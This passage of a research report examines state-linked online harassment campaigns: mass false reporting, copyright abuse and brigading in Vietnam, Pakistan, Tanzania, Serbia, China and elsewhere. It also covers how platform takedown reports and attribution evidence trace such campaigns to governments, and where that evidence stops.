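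The other source is PGI's *Andromeda* (2022), which the investigations firm PGI says it wrote in response to requests from Meta. The circulating copy is on a researcher's website, so its provenance is less certain than that of Meta's own reports. PGI's investigators joined a private group with 16,400 members that they identified as part of Force 47. They concluded that the military sets overall objectives and lets each military zone decide how to meet them. Their human sources suggested that the people running the core groups were on the military payroll, while volunteers did most of the daily work. Ordinary members proposed targets, and administrators approved the ones that interested them. The group also chose YouTube channels to report. This is consistent with LIV (2024), in which the pro-democracy group Legal Initiatives for Vietnam accuses state-backed trolls of making false reports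 on both Facebook and YouTube.

If PGI is right, members of the public nominate critics as targets in Force 47's groups, and people paid by the army choose among them. In Ecuador, by contrast, the president named a critic and the public went after him. The Force 47 campaigns would therefore be state-directed even when a volunteer suggested the target. None of this evidence shows who was behind the network that Meta removed in December 2021.

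### Pakistan, Tanzania and Indonesia

Platforms have removed similar networks in other countries, but the evidence of government involvement is weaker in all three cases below than it is for Force 47.

| Network | Size | Organisers | Known success | Evidence of state direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, E47 (removed July 2021) | More than 3,400 members in 2020 | Volunteers, including police and soldiers | Facebook locked some of the pages it targeted | Police acted on its tips, but nobody has shown who commanded it |
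| Vietnam (removed December 2021) | Not published | Not named; some sold takedowns | Not published | None from Meta |
| Pakistan (removed August 2020) | 453 Facebook and 107 Instagram accounts, 103 Pages, 78 Groups | Unknown individuals in Pakistan | 208 reported accounts went offline, for unknown reasons | One member's alleged work for "agencies" |
| Tanzania (announced December 2021) | 268 Twitter accounts | Unknown, perhaps partly a foreign contractor | At least two suspensions, later reversed | The choice of targets |
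| Indonesia (removed April–June 2022) | About 2,800 accounts, Groups and Pages | Not named | Not published | None |

Facebook gave part of the Pakistani network to researchers before removing it. Grossman, Ewald and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting for Duty*, found that the network targeted people who criticised Islam, the government or the army, and members of the Ahmadi religious minority. Organisers in small private groups appear to have chosen whom to report. They then sent lists of up to 80 profiles to larger groups, where members reported them, some with software that automated part of the work. Members don't seem to have received anything in return and appear to have joined in out of patriotism and religious duty, much like the volunteers in Vietnam. Some groups told members to use fake accounts, which let Facebook remove the network as coordinated inauthentic behaviour before it had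 a rule on mass reporting.

The organisers boasted of more than 200 successes. Grossman and colleagues found that 208 accounts the network had reported were no longer online, but could not tell whether the complaints were the reason. Many of these accounts had intentionally insulting fake names, which broke Facebook's rules anyway. Two of the more prominent targets, the human rights activist Mohammad Jibran Nasir and an Ahmadi association, were still online.

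The best sign of a state link is a single post paying tribute to a dead member, which said he had also worked with "agencies", apparently meaning the intelligence services or the army. The claim is unverified, and the researchers thought the network's propaganda was cruder than that of an earlier network, which Facebook had linked to the Pakistani military's public relations wing in 2019. ThePrint has since summarised a Drop Site News investigation which alleges that the army enlisted thousands of field officers to create fake accounts and attack its critics. That makes a military role in online harassment more plausible in general, but it doesn't connect the army to the 2020 network.

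The Tanzanian network used copyright law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law, protects platforms from liability for their users' copyright violations if they meet certain conditions, which include having a system for handling complaints. This gives a platform a legal reason to remove a post first and ask questions later. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *The New Copyright Trolls*, the operators copied tweets by critics of the ruling party onto websites, gave the copies false earlier dates and accused the critics of stealing their own words. (Forging this kind of evidence is also a task that generative AI could make easier.)

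The best-known target was Kigogo, an anonymous whistleblowing account. Twitter suspended it shortly before Tanzania's October 2020 election, after more than 300 copyright complaints, according to the BBC's *Tanzania 'using Twitter's copyright policy to silence activists'*. Anyone contesting a copyright complaint has to give their personal details, so the account's owner had to either stay silent or risk exposure.

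Many of the network's accounts with African personas had previously used Russian ones, which led Twitter to suggest that somebody had outsourced part of the work to a Russian-speaking country. This is evidence of a contractor, but it doesn't show who paid. A ministry, the ruling party or a rich supporter could have. It is also a reason not to call the operation grassroots, because the accounts were fake and the false complaints needed no community behind them.

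Press Gazette describes others using the same tactic against the British outlet *Byline Times*, and reports that media outlets in Nicaragua received copyright complaints for publishing President Daniel Ortega's speeches. Tanzania appears to have since blocked X (formerly Twitter). OONI (2025), which measures internet censorship, reports that the platform has been inaccessible on Tanzanian networks since May 2025.

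The Indonesian network falsely reported people for hate speech, terrorism, bullying and impersonation. Nimmo and colleagues write that most of the complaints concerned people in Indonesia, mainly in the Wahhabi community, which follows a strict form of Sunni Islam. They name no organiser, and a religious dispute would explain the choice of targets without official involvement. A network of this size can form without a known sponsor, so mass reporting of a government's critics does not by itself show that the government arranged it.

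### Measuring the harm

The Tanzanian network helped to silence a prominent government critic just before an election, even though its accounts had an average of nine followers and 166 of them had none. Its effect is better measured by the audience the critic lost than by how many people saw its posts, which is how researchers often judge propaganda.

The effect of these complaints would be better measured by how many accounts went offline, for how long and when. Nguyen Van Dai, a Vietnamese activist, told Radio Free Asia that attackers had got his account suspended five times in 2021 for about a month each time, or almost half the year in total. Viet Tan's *The Vietnamese military has a troll army and Facebook is its weapon*, a republished 2023 article, reports that another activist, who moved to Los Angeles after nearly seven years in a Vietnamese prison, found that the news had moved on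 by the time he could restore a post. A platform can therefore give attackers most of what they want even if it corrects every mistake. Some critics also leave the platform. The Association of Brave Writers, a Vietnamese dissident group, moved to another website after repeated complaints and penalties on Facebook.

These reports come mostly from the targets, who can see that a post was removed but not why. Facebook disputed some of them. Warofka told Mai Khoi in 2019 that Facebook had reviewed accounts targeted by E47 and found that it had penalized them correctly. Facebook did not publish the review, so outsiders cannot check its finding.

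A government can also ask a platform to remove something. Amnesty International's Ming Yu Hah told The Intercept in 2020 that legal requests had become Vietnam's preferred weapon and that Facebook complied with 95% of them. But false complaints have two advantages for the government. Facebook counts legal restrictions in its transparency reports, whereas a removal under its own rules leaves no public trace of the government's interest. A legal restriction also normally applies only inside the country, while a suspension silences the account everywhere. When the blogger Nguyen Ngoc Nhu Quynh left prison for exile in the United States in 2018 and opened new profiles, E47 began reporting those too.

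Meta's investigators have so far tackled mass reporting mainly by finding and removing networks by hand. Nimmo and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the company planned to add automated detection as it learned how the networks behaved. It is unclear whether this has helped Vietnamese users. A human rights assessment of Facebook in Vietnam, summarised in LIV's *New Report* (2025), found that moderation was still suppressing legitimate civic content. The finding covers mistakes of every kind, and LIV would need to know how many complaints preceded each removal to identify the mistakes that began with bulk complaints.

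## What do platform takedown reports show about who does the work?

Meta announced the removal of the Vietnamese and Indonesian mass-reporting networks in takedown reports, which are among the main public sources on covert influence operations. By the end of 2024, Meta's list had about 90 entries going back to 2017. According to the *Security* page on its transparency site, Meta has reported removing more than 200 networks, including networks of hackers as well as propagandists.

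Meta's investigations often begin with a lead from outside the company. The Russian news outlet Fontanka exposed Cyber Front Z, a troll farm in St Petersburg, and researchers at Clemson University noticed part of a Malaysian one, which they first thought was Chinese. Meta's staff then look for other accounts with the same technical traces or habits and decide how far the network extends. They remove the whole network at once, which makes it harder for the operators to come back.

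Meta's published entry on a network is usually a few paragraphs long. It gives the number of accounts, Pages and Groups, how many people followed them, where the operators were, how much they spent on advertising and whom they targeted. It also says who Meta thinks was behind the network, though often only that the investigation "found links to" a government, party or company. Meta usually doesn't publish the evidence for those links.

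These figures are counts of accounts, not people. Meta removed 1,082 Cyber Front Z accounts, nearly all of them on Instagram, and estimated that a few dozen people ran the Instagram accounts. The totals leave out sincere users who joined in, unless Meta removed their accounts too. The reports also contain mistakes. Meta's report on a Serbian network gives the number of Instagram accounts as 100 in one sentence and 1,060 in the summary on the next page.

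### Rules for fake accounts and rules for real people

Until 2021, Meta's security teams mainly took down political networks for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, a rule that applies only when fake accounts are central to the operation. The rule dates from 2017 and was a response to Russian operations like the IRA's. It doesn't cover people who harass someone under their own names, which is why Facebook told the Vietnamese singer Mai Khoi in 2019 that E47 could stay on the platform.

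The 2020 US election made this gap harder to ignore. According to *FB cracks down on harmful real networks, using playbook against fakes* (2021), a Reuters story carried by Inquirer, Facebook teams had long debated what to do about large movements of real users who broke its rules. A leaked internal report on the January 2021 Capitol riot found that the company had "little policy around coordinated authentic harm". Facebook began enforcing three new rules that year.

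| Rule | What Meta removes | Must the accounts be fake? | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated inauthentic behaviour | Networks that try to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal | Yes, fake accounts must be central | 2017 |
| Mass reporting | Networks that file false complaints to get accounts or posts taken down | No | 2021 |
| Brigading | Networks that send repeated messages or mass-comment to harass or silence someone | No | 2021 |
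| Coordinated violating networks | Groups that work together to break other rules, such as those on hate speech or incitement | No | 2021 |

Facebook already had a rule against harassment, but moderators applied it to one post or account at a time. Five thousand comments in an afternoon calling a doctor a disgrace could drive the doctor offline, even though each comment might be acceptable on its own. Gleicher (2021), Facebook's head of security policy, made this argument for the rule on coordinated violations in *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks*. He was explaining why Facebook had removed a network associated with Querdenken, a German movement against Covid restrictions. The network's members had kept posting hate speech and incitement even though Facebook had taken down individual posts many times.

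One objection to these takedowns is that activists also organise, and often want to overwhelm somebody. The Harvard law lecturer Evelyn Douek told Reuters that "a lot of the time problematic behavior will look very close to social movements". A thousand customers who complain to a company about its treatment of workers are doing much of what a brigade does. To address this, Meta has staff investigate each network by hand and remove its core instead of everyone who agrees with it. That reduces the risk of silencing a legitimate campaign, but it is slow, and the result depends on what the staff think the campaign was for.

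### V_V and harassment without a sponsor

Meta's first brigading takedown, in December 2021, targeted a network in Italy and France that belonged to V_V, an anti-vaccination conspiracy movement. Its members attacked doctors, journalists and elected officials by flooding their posts, and those of news organisations, with comments. Gleicher wrote that they used a mixture of real, duplicate and fake accounts. Meta did not publish the total number of accounts, but AFP (2021) reported that the movement may have posted tens of thousands of comments. Supporters also posted swastikas and called doctors and media workers "Nazi supporters", and they did the same on YouTube, Twitter and the Russian network VKontakte. Graphika's *Viral Vendetta* (2021) describes the campaign as "psychological warfare" against advocates of vaccination.

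Meta linked all this to the movement and not to any government. V_V's supporters needed nobody to choose their targets, write their slogans or pay them. A doctor they targeted would have seen hundreds of strangers arrive at once and repeat the same insults, much as in a state-backed attack. Scale and coordination are therefore poor evidence of state involvement.

In August 2022, Nimmo and colleagues described a brigading network in India. About 300 accounts on Facebook and Instagram called on others to harass activists, comedians and actors whose posts they considered offensive to Hindus. When a target hid or deleted a post, members celebrated a "successful raid". Meta did not attribute the network to the ruling party's IT cell or any other sponsor, and people who felt their religion had been insulted would not have needed a sponsor to do this.

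### Takedowns linked to governments and ruling parties

The table is a selection from Meta's reports of networks that attacked a government's opponents. Meta linked each network to a government, a ruling party or, in Cyber Front Z's case, people from a known troll farm.

| Network and date of report | What Meta removed | Who made the material and posted it | Did real users join in? | Link that Meta claimed |
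|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan, October 2020 | Mostly Pages, in the thousands | Operators of Pages made to look like personal profiles | Unclear | The ruling party's youth organisation |
| Russia (Cyber Front Z), August 2022 | 45 Facebook and 1,037 Instagram accounts | Paid staff in an office | Organisers invited them, with little success | People associated with past IRA activity |
| Serbia, February 2023 | 5,374 Facebook accounts, 12 Groups, and 100 or 1,060 Instagram accounts | Party and state employees across the country | Meta describes none | The ruling party's "Internet Team" and state employees |
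| Cuba, February 2023 | 363 Facebook accounts, 270 Pages, 229 Groups, 72 Instagram accounts | Fake accounts and invented online personalities | Operators asked them to report critics, without success | The government and its "various entities" |
| Bolivia, February 2023 | 1,041 Facebook accounts, 450 Pages, 14 Groups, 130 Instagram accounts | People in an office in Santa Cruz and elsewhere | Possibly, as "digital warriors" | The government and the ruling party, MAS |

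Cyber Front Z appeared in March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, and presented itself as a patriotic movement. On its public Telegram channel, which had more than 100,000 followers, organisers listed politicians, celebrities and news outlets that had supported Ukraine and urged followers to flood them with comments. It also had an office. Fontanka reported that several hundred people worked there for 45,000 roubles a month (about $440 at the time), and that each had to post 200 times a day from fake accounts. Nimmo and colleagues think the staff did this to make the appeals to followers look successful.

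There is little sign that the appeals worked. The organisers asked followers to comment on the Instagram account of Sanna Marin, then Finland's prime minister, but weeks later no such comments had appeared. When the troll farm targeted a post by Finland's defence minister, 255 accounts commented, of which almost 200 were from Ukraine and just over 20 belonged to the troll farm. Russia had blocked Facebook and Instagram that March, which might explain why Russian volunteers stayed away. But the organisers also directed followers to YouTube, which Russians could still use, and Meta's investigators found no high volume of pro-Russian comments on the channels the organisers listed.

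Some of the paid staff slipped pro-Ukrainian comments in among their assigned ones, perhaps to sabotage the operation. According to Fontanka, managers told staff not to be insulting, presumably so that platforms would not remove the comments. None of the comments Meta reviewed broke its content rules. It is therefore debatable whether this was harassment, although the purpose was plainly to swamp people who had spoken up for Ukraine.

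Cyber Front Z was also a borderline case of what Meta calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Meta has a less serious category, *inauthentic behaviour*, which *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (Gleicher, 2020) describes as activity that does not rise to the level of the coordinated kind. Typical examples are spammers who use crude fake accounts to make their posts look popular. Cyber Front Z's accounts were also crude, and they only commented. Meta put the network in the more serious category because staff mostly wrote original comments for carefully chosen targets, and because the organisers had invented a grassroots movement to hide a company. An operation that used real volunteers to post the same comments would not have met the second criterion, because the movement would have been genuine.

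In Serbia, the operators were real supporters in one sense, because they worked for the ruling Serbian Progressive Party or for the state, but they used fake accounts. Nimmo and colleagues wrote in February 2023 that the operators worked from across Serbia, unlike the staff of troll farms in Russia, Albania and Nicaragua, who shared offices. The Serbian operators praised President Aleksandar Vučić, posted memes about his opponents and commented on news websites as well as on social media. The network spent at least $150,000 on advertising.

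Meta took several years to connect one network to Serbia's ruling party. In 2020 it blocked a web application that let operators log into social media and comment on news sites, which journalists at Balkan Insight had reported on. The same year, after a tip from Twitter, it removed a cluster of fake accounts, but only as spam. Later research connected the application and the accounts to a single network and to the party. Someone reading about the 2020 removal at the time would have learned nothing about the Serbian government, which is a reason not to treat an unattributed takedown as evidence that no state was involved.

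The Azerbaijani operators exploited Facebook's rules on Pages, which are meant for businesses and public figures. Facebook allows each person only one personal account but lets them run many Pages. The operators gave Pages the names and photographs of ordinary people, so that a small group could comment on posts by news outlets and opposition politicians as if it were a crowd. People in the ruling party's youth organisation may have hoped for government jobs, as Ireli's volunteers did, but Facebook's attribution does not show whether they were volunteers or paid.

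The Bolivian network's operators harassed the opposition, ran Pages that posed as independent news outlets, and used fake accounts to file large numbers of false complaints against opposition figures and news organisations. Journalists had reported that some operators worked from a "bunker" in Santa Cruz. Some claimed to belong to a group called Guerreros Digitales, or "digital warriors", a name that party volunteers might choose. Meta banned the group but did not say how many of its members had salaries.

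In Cuba, the operators created fictional personalities with their own logos and hashtags, who mocked critics as "worms" and asked the public to report these critics. About 510,000 accounts had joined the network's Groups. Some members may have abused the critics on their own, but the report gives no figure, and Meta's total would not include them.

Some takedowns with a government link don't belong in the table. In 2022, Meta connected 596 Facebook accounts in Malaysia to the Royal Malaysia Police. The accounts praised the police and accused the government's critics of corruption, but Meta described no attempt to harass anyone.

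Meta's two reports from 2026 contain no clear example of a state harassing its critics. The closest is in the March *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which attributed a domestic network to the Pakistani military's public relations wing. The network's 23 Facebook accounts, 8 Pages and 14 Instagram accounts mostly promoted national unity by posing as people from Balochistan, a province with a separatist movement. The operators also used AI tools to identify potential targets, but Meta did not say what they did to those targets.

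In the 2026 reports, real people mainly supplied material for the networks to share. Meta removed one Iranian network in late 2025, before it found a real audience. A small group of its "creator" accounts, with detailed American biographies, reshared posts by well-known pro-Palestinian figures and tagged them, and a larger ring of simpler accounts liked and commented on the results. The IRA had similarly retweeted Americans, but the Iranian operators hoped the influencers would repost them in return. Meta's August *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes Russian networks that likewise promoted genuine news articles to appear credible.

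### What outside researchers found in the removed accounts

Meta gives vetted researchers access to material from the networks it removes. Twitter was more open and published the tweets of accounts it attributed to state operations, so outsiders could check how the operators behaved.

*Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations* (Pote, Elmas and colleagues, 2025) used 43 of these datasets, released between 2018 and 2021, to study how operators flood someone's posts with replies. The datasets contained almost 17.9 million replies to people outside the operations. The researchers called a tweet "targeted" if it received at least five direct replies from accounts in the operations, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. They found 96,041 targeted tweets by 15,016 people and organisations, of which 34,185, by 5,983 of them, were still available to study.

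Most attacks were small and fast. The typical targeted tweet received eight replies from the operation, although 54 tweets received more than 1,000. The median delay before a reply was three hours. Operators attacked most targets only once. The targets had a median of 22,540 followers, and many were journalists, news organisations, politicians or state officials.

Pote and colleagues looked more closely at two campaigns. The Serbian campaign had the most targets of any, 1,175. About 648 of them were in Serbia, and the researchers' breakdown by profession includes 102 journalists, 99 state officials, 76 news organisations and 43 politicians. Twitter removed the accounts behind this campaign in an earlier action than Meta's, but both sets of accounts supported the same president and party, so the two companies' findings reinforce each other. The Egyptian campaign had 372 targets across several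 countries, with more in Saudi Arabia (74) than in Egypt (39).

These figures overstate the amount of harassment, because the researchers' definition of a "reply attack" includes replies that support the author. Serbian operators sent friendly replies to make Vučić and his party look popular and hostile ones to make the opposition look unpopular. Some of the 99 state officials probably received praise. Identifying who was abused would require reading the replies.

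The researchers also trained a model to recognise targeted tweets, comparing 3,866 of them with the same number of later tweets from the same accounts. Given one targeted and one ordinary tweet, it would rank the targeted one as more suspicious about 88% of the time. A second model, trained to separate members of the operation from other accounts that replied, scored 97%. Because the models do not rely on an operation's topic, they could in principle help protect journalists anywhere.

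The second score is less impressive than it sounds because only 7,670 of the 881,918 accounts that replied to the targeted tweets belonged to an operation. Suppose a platform set the model to catch 90% of those accounts while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag about 6,900 accounts correctly and almost 44,000 wrongly. These rates are an illustration, not the researchers' results. A platform could use the model to choose which accounts its staff should review, but not to suspend accounts automatically.

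Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, tried to find operators by looking for accounts that behaved alike, such as by sharing the same links or retweeting the same posts. They used 49 million tweets from operations in China, Cuba, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, Iran, Russia and Venezuela, and from ordinary users who posted on the same topics. Methods from earlier research, with their original settings, did little better than guessing. A new model that combined five kinds of similarity did much better, and more than 95% of the accounts it flagged in the hardest tests were operators.

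Most work on coordination assumes that genuine users act independently. But people in a harassment community act together, as the activists who attacked the White Helmets did, so a model looking for similar behaviour could mistake them for state operators. If a state did encourage them, Twitter would probably not have included them in its takedown datasets, so researchers would have labelled them as ordinary users and trained the model to ignore them.

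Some removed networks hardly reached anyone. In the six networks that Twitter removed around the 2022 US midterm elections, 592,333 of 705,864 tweets (84%) received no likes. That would be a failure for an operation meant to persuade voters, but likes matter less for harassment. Twitter notifies people of replies to their tweets, so a threat that nobody likes can still frighten the person who receives it.

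### What the reports miss

In most of the cases in the table, the people who posted the attacks seem to have belonged to the organisation behind the network. A *selection effect* explains this better than the idea that governments rarely need volunteers, which contradicts much of the evidence from the Philippines, China and Vietnam. Meta's best-developed rule is about fake accounts, so its investigators mostly find operations that use them.

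Takedown reports could greatly overstate how often staff do the work. Suppose there are 100 state-backed harassment campaigns, half run by staff with fake accounts and half carried out by real supporters. If Meta finds and publishes 60% of the first half and 6% of the second, its reports will contain 30 campaigns run by staff and three by supporters. Staff would then account for 91% of the reported campaigns, when the true figure is 50%. Nobody has measured the real detection rates, so researchers can't correct for this distortion.

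Takedown reports probably miss some state-linked harassment by real people. Many Force 47 groups stayed on Facebook after Reuters identified them, because their members used their real names. Meta also said in March 2026 that it tries to report comprehensively only on coordinated inauthentic behaviour and publishes a selection of its other work. Its August 2026 report has sections on scams, terrorism and spyware companies, among others, but none on brigading or mass reporting. Meta may have found fewer networks that do these things, looked for them less or not written about them.

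Attribution further limits which cases the reports link to a state. Meta's investigators can connect a fake account to a government through traces such as a shared device or network connection. A president who names a critic on television leaves no such trace on his followers' accounts. If Meta had removed the Ecuadorians who attacked Crudo Ecuador, it might have described them as an independent brigade, just as it described V_V. When a takedown report names no sponsor, readers cannot tell from it whether a movement had no state behind it or took its cue from a speech.

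Platform rules may also change what governments do. Gleicher noted in 2021 that operators were deliberately blurring the line between authentic and inauthentic activity. As platforms get better at catching fake accounts, real supporters become more useful by comparison. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) has a section on Russia's use of "authentic operators" in sub-Saharan Africa, so the company sees some of this activity. If more operators have switched to real supporters, the reports have become less representative, and a fall in takedowns would not mean a fall in state-backed harassment.

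Fake accounts are not a reliable sign of paid staff, though. A volunteer in Pakistan's mass-reporting network might have used one because an organiser suggested it, and a Serbian civil servant might have believed everything he posted under a false name. The reports therefore omit many volunteers who use their own names and may count some who use fake names as state staff.

The selection effect does not undermine the individual cases. If Meta is right about Serbia, party employees ran thousands of fake accounts, however many sincere supporters also took part. A tally of takedowns also gives a minimum number of governments or ruling parties linked to such networks. It cannot show what share of state-backed harassment volunteers carry out, whether that share is growing, or whether a country missing from the list has such networks. Rodrigo Duterte's admitted use of trolls and the BJP's list of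 journalists came to light through sources other than takedown reports.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by sampling journalists, collecting all the abuse each one receives, and measuring how much of it comes from accounts that platforms later remove as part of a state operation. Data from Pote and colleagues give a rough first look. Even on tweets that state operations had deliberately targeted, fewer than 1% of the accounts that replied belonged to the operation. The rest include admirers, bystanders and people joining an argument, and many of them probably replied to a few very popular tweets. Nobody has counted how many were harassers or established what brought them there.

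## How is harassment traced to a government, and where does the proof stop?

People who say a government was "behind" an online attack are often making four claims at once. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the people who have that evidence rarely make the claims themselves.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Who has the evidence | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coordination*: the accounts acted together | Identical images or wording, batches of new accounts, shared hashtags | Anyone who can collect the posts | Fans, activists or spammers organising themselves |
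| *Location*: people in a certain country ran them | Login addresses and device data; posting hours and fonts are weaker clues | The platform, while outsiders have only the weaker clues | Emigrants, neighbouring countries, or software that disguises a user's location |
| *State control*: a state body ran them | Orders, contracts, staff records, testimony from insiders | Police, intelligence agencies and leakers; sometimes a platform | A private firm, or an official acting alone |
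| *Cause*: that body set off the abuse by real users | Who posted first, what users saw before they joined in, how often such attacks happen anyway | Platforms, in part; outsiders can usually see only the order of posts | Real users reacting to the same news |

Tracing accounts to a country does not prove that its government controls them. In *The Challenges of Countering Influence Operations*, Thomas, Thompson and Wanless (2020) studied thirteen websites that published inflammatory articles about Muslims. Facebook accounts based in Israel had offered content to people who ran pages in other countries, in return for administrator rights. Many of the pages' readers were genuine. The operators probably earned advertising money from the sites, and Thomas and colleagues could not tell whether their motives were political, commercial or both. An investigator who knew only the accounts' location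 might have blamed the Israeli government.

A state can also control accounts without drawing in volunteers, or prompt a campaign by people it does not control. The paid staff of Cyber Front Z posted plenty of comments, but few volunteers followed them. In Ecuador, a television broadcast is good evidence that President Correa prompted the search for Crudo Ecuador. That evidence would be just as good if every account that joined in had belonged to a sincere supporter.

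### From suspicious tweets to a police unit

In June 2022, researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), the think tank that published Vicky Xu's report on Uyghur labour, described a Twitter campaign against women of Asian descent who report on China. *Smart Asian women are the new targets of CCP global online repression*, published on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, reports that at least 367 fake accounts had been pushing the hashtag #TraitorJiayangFan since 19 April. Jiayang Fan is a staff writer at The New Yorker who has not lived in China since childhood. At least 112 accounts also posted more than 500 tweets in 24 hours about Muyi Xiao of The New York Times, and 54 of those accounts were created on a single day in April.

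Fifty-four Twitter accounts were created on the same day and, weeks later, began attacking the same reporter. This is strong evidence of coordination, because strangers are very unlikely to act this way. Many of the accounts also used photographs of real women copied from other websites, and they repeatedly shared the same images.

The evidence of location was less direct. The tweets often contained double-byte characters, which are common in Chinese, Japanese and Korean fonts. Most of the abuse appeared during Beijing business hours, and the accounts were much quieter over China's holiday from 30 April to 4 May. That November, in The Strategist's *Musk's Twitter takeover comes as the CCP steps up its targeting* (2022), ASPI counted 582 tweets about Xu in the same campaign, from at least 199 accounts over eleven days. 92% of them appeared between 9 am and 5 pm in Beijing, with a lull at lunchtime.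 If the tweets had been spread evenly around the clock, about 33% would have appeared in those hours.

Fonts show what kind of keyboard somebody uses, but a Chinese speaker in Vancouver may use the same one. Posting times that match Beijing office hours also match those in Singapore, Taiwan and Western Australia, which share its time zone. Nationalists acting in their spare time would presumably post more at lunch and in the evening, so the office-hours pattern suggests that people were doing this as a job, but it does not show who employed them.

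To trace the accounts to the Chinese state, ASPI compared them with older ones. Some had earlier denied human rights abuses in Xinjiang, and others had used #USCyberHegemony, a hashtag from a campaign accusing the United States of hacking other countries. ASPI concluded that the accounts were probably part of Spamouflage, a network of fake and hijacked accounts. Researchers first noticed the network during the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and Twitter attributed it to the Chinese government that year.

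This kind of argument has two weaknesses. Anyone can copy a hashtag or an image, including a volunteer who admires the original campaign. The argument can also become circular if researchers recognise Spamouflage by its habits, because they will then apply the 2019 attribution to every new network with similar habits, whether or not the same people run it. ASPI was also close to the dispute, since Xu worked there and the institute had been a target.

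Twitter could investigate the accounts because it could see how they logged in. A spokesperson told VOA, for *Female Asian Journalists Face Harassment in Allegedly Beijing-Backed Campaign*, that the activity was part of Spamouflage and that the company had suspended more than 400 accounts. This makes it almost certain that the accounts were coordinated and much more likely that they were run from China. The evidence for state control depends only on Twitter's 2019 attribution, in which the company said it had "reliable evidence" of a state-backed operation but named no agency. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said China condemned the harassment and objected to anyone linking it to the government without evidence.

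### Which part of the state?

Researchers had been guessing for years which agency ran Spamouflage. Zhang, Hoja and Latimore (2023), in *Gaming public opinion*, a study for ASPI, noted that its operators were careless. One had posted screenshots of a desktop instead of finished images, and some videos looked as if someone had filmed them on a phone. Zhang and colleagues thought this pointed to a commercial firm or hired commentators rather than security or military officers. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had ruled out the military for similar reasons and suggested the party's Propaganda Department, its United Front Work Department, or both. ProPublica had linked the network to a Beijing marketing company, but Zhang and colleagues found that evidence inconclusive.

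Zhang and colleagues traced some operators of a related campaign to Yancheng, a city in Jiangsu province, and thought they might work for the local police. The researchers inferred from a browser tab in an operator's accidental screenshot that the Chinese agencies behind the campaign had probably named it "Operation Honey Badger".

In April 2023, US prosecutors unsealed a criminal complaint against 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police. They allege that the officers belonged to a Beijing unit, the 912 Special Project Working Group, which created thousands of fake personas to attack critics and spread propaganda. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*, investigators obtained a guide that taught new members to set up fake accounts with temporary email addresses and to interact with other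 users so that they did not appear to be flooding a platform. They also found written instructions to produce articles and videos on assigned themes, and a standing order from headquarters to harass one critic. The unit tracked its members' performance and rewarded those who ran several personas without getting caught.

Unlike the evidence from office hours and fonts, these documents, if authentic, show that a police ministry chose the targets and topics and that its own officers wrote the posts. Nyst and Monaco would call this state-executed trolling. Stars and Stripes (2023) describes an exchange from the complaint in which one Facebook user posted a video mocking a critic, and three others with English names agreed with the poster. Prosecutors say all four accounts were fake.

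A criminal complaint is an allegation that requires only probable cause, and the law presumes the officers innocent. They are charged with conspiring to send threats and to commit harassment across state or national borders, according to Lawfare. All 34 are believed to be in China, so a trial is unlikely and a defence lawyer may never get to challenge the documents. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations. The Strategist's *CCP's increasingly sophisticated cyber-enabled influence operation* (2023) calls the complaint the first "definitive" public attribution of such activity to a specific Chinese agency, but "detailed" would be a better word because the allegations have not been tested in court.

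The complaint also does not complete the case about the women. O'Sullivan, Devine and Gordon, in *China is using the world's largest known online disinformation operation*, report for CNN that the complaint does not mention Spamouflage, though a Meta spokesperson and private researchers told them that the activity it describes belongs to that network. Prosecutors did not name the victims, and those reporters recognised or described, such as the exiled businessman Guo Wengui and a leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests, were not the journalists in ASPI's analysis.

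The connection between the police and the attacks on Fan therefore depends on three judgements: that the accounts that attacked her belong to Spamouflage, that Spamouflage is one operation, and that the police unit ran it, or at least the part that targeted her. If, for illustration, each judgement had a 90% chance of being right and the three were independent, the chance that all were right would be about 73%.

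In *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (August 2023), Meta said it had tied the various clusters together as one operation across more than 50 platforms and apps, and linked them to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. Ben Nimmo, then at Meta, told Michigan Public (2023) that researchers had long suspected this but had not been able to prove it. Unlike those researchers, Meta had evidence that operators in different parts of China appeared to be "centrally provisioned with internet access and content" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2023).

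"Individuals associated with" is still a weaker claim than "the police ministry". It could cover serving officers, contractors or people who used to work for the police. The company probably chose this wording because its servers record connections and devices, but not who employs the people using them.

### Did the fake accounts bring out the real ones?

None of this evidence supports the claim about cause, and the evidence on Fan's hashtag suggests the opposite. ASPI found in November 2022 that only fake accounts were keeping #TraitorJiayangFan in use, with more than 400 of them posting at least 4,300 tweets that year. If that is right, they had not drawn in a crowd of real users, at least under that hashtag. Under one post by Jane Wang, an activist in Britain, ASPI counted more than 588 abusive replies, all from fake accounts.

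Real people also attacked these women, but apparently by other routes. Melissa Chan, a journalist in Berlin who has received rape and death threats over her coverage of China, told VOA that some came from anonymous accounts but "plenty" came from "real users". In July 2022, *Global Times*' spin-off account Bu Yidao published an article about Xu that later had more than 75,000 comments, mostly calling for her execution, according to ASPI. A state newspaper's staff named her and the abuse appeared directly below, so the evidence that officials prompted ordinary users is fairly good in this case. All of that evidence is public, so nobody needed login data to find it.

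The women seem to have been attacked at the same time by employees using fake accounts to pose as a crowd and by a large number of real people. A target reading her notifications would have had trouble telling them apart, and so would a researcher who assumed that the fake accounts explained the activity of the real ones.

### Do governments work together?

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about coordination from the same data. In *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) analysed 84,262 accounts that Twitter had linked to state-backed operations, along with about 120 million of their tweets. Among thirteen countries, they found accounts from one country retweeting, quoting, mentioning or replying to accounts from another. They concluded that governments were deliberately collaborating, for example Cuba with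 Venezuela and Russia with Iran.

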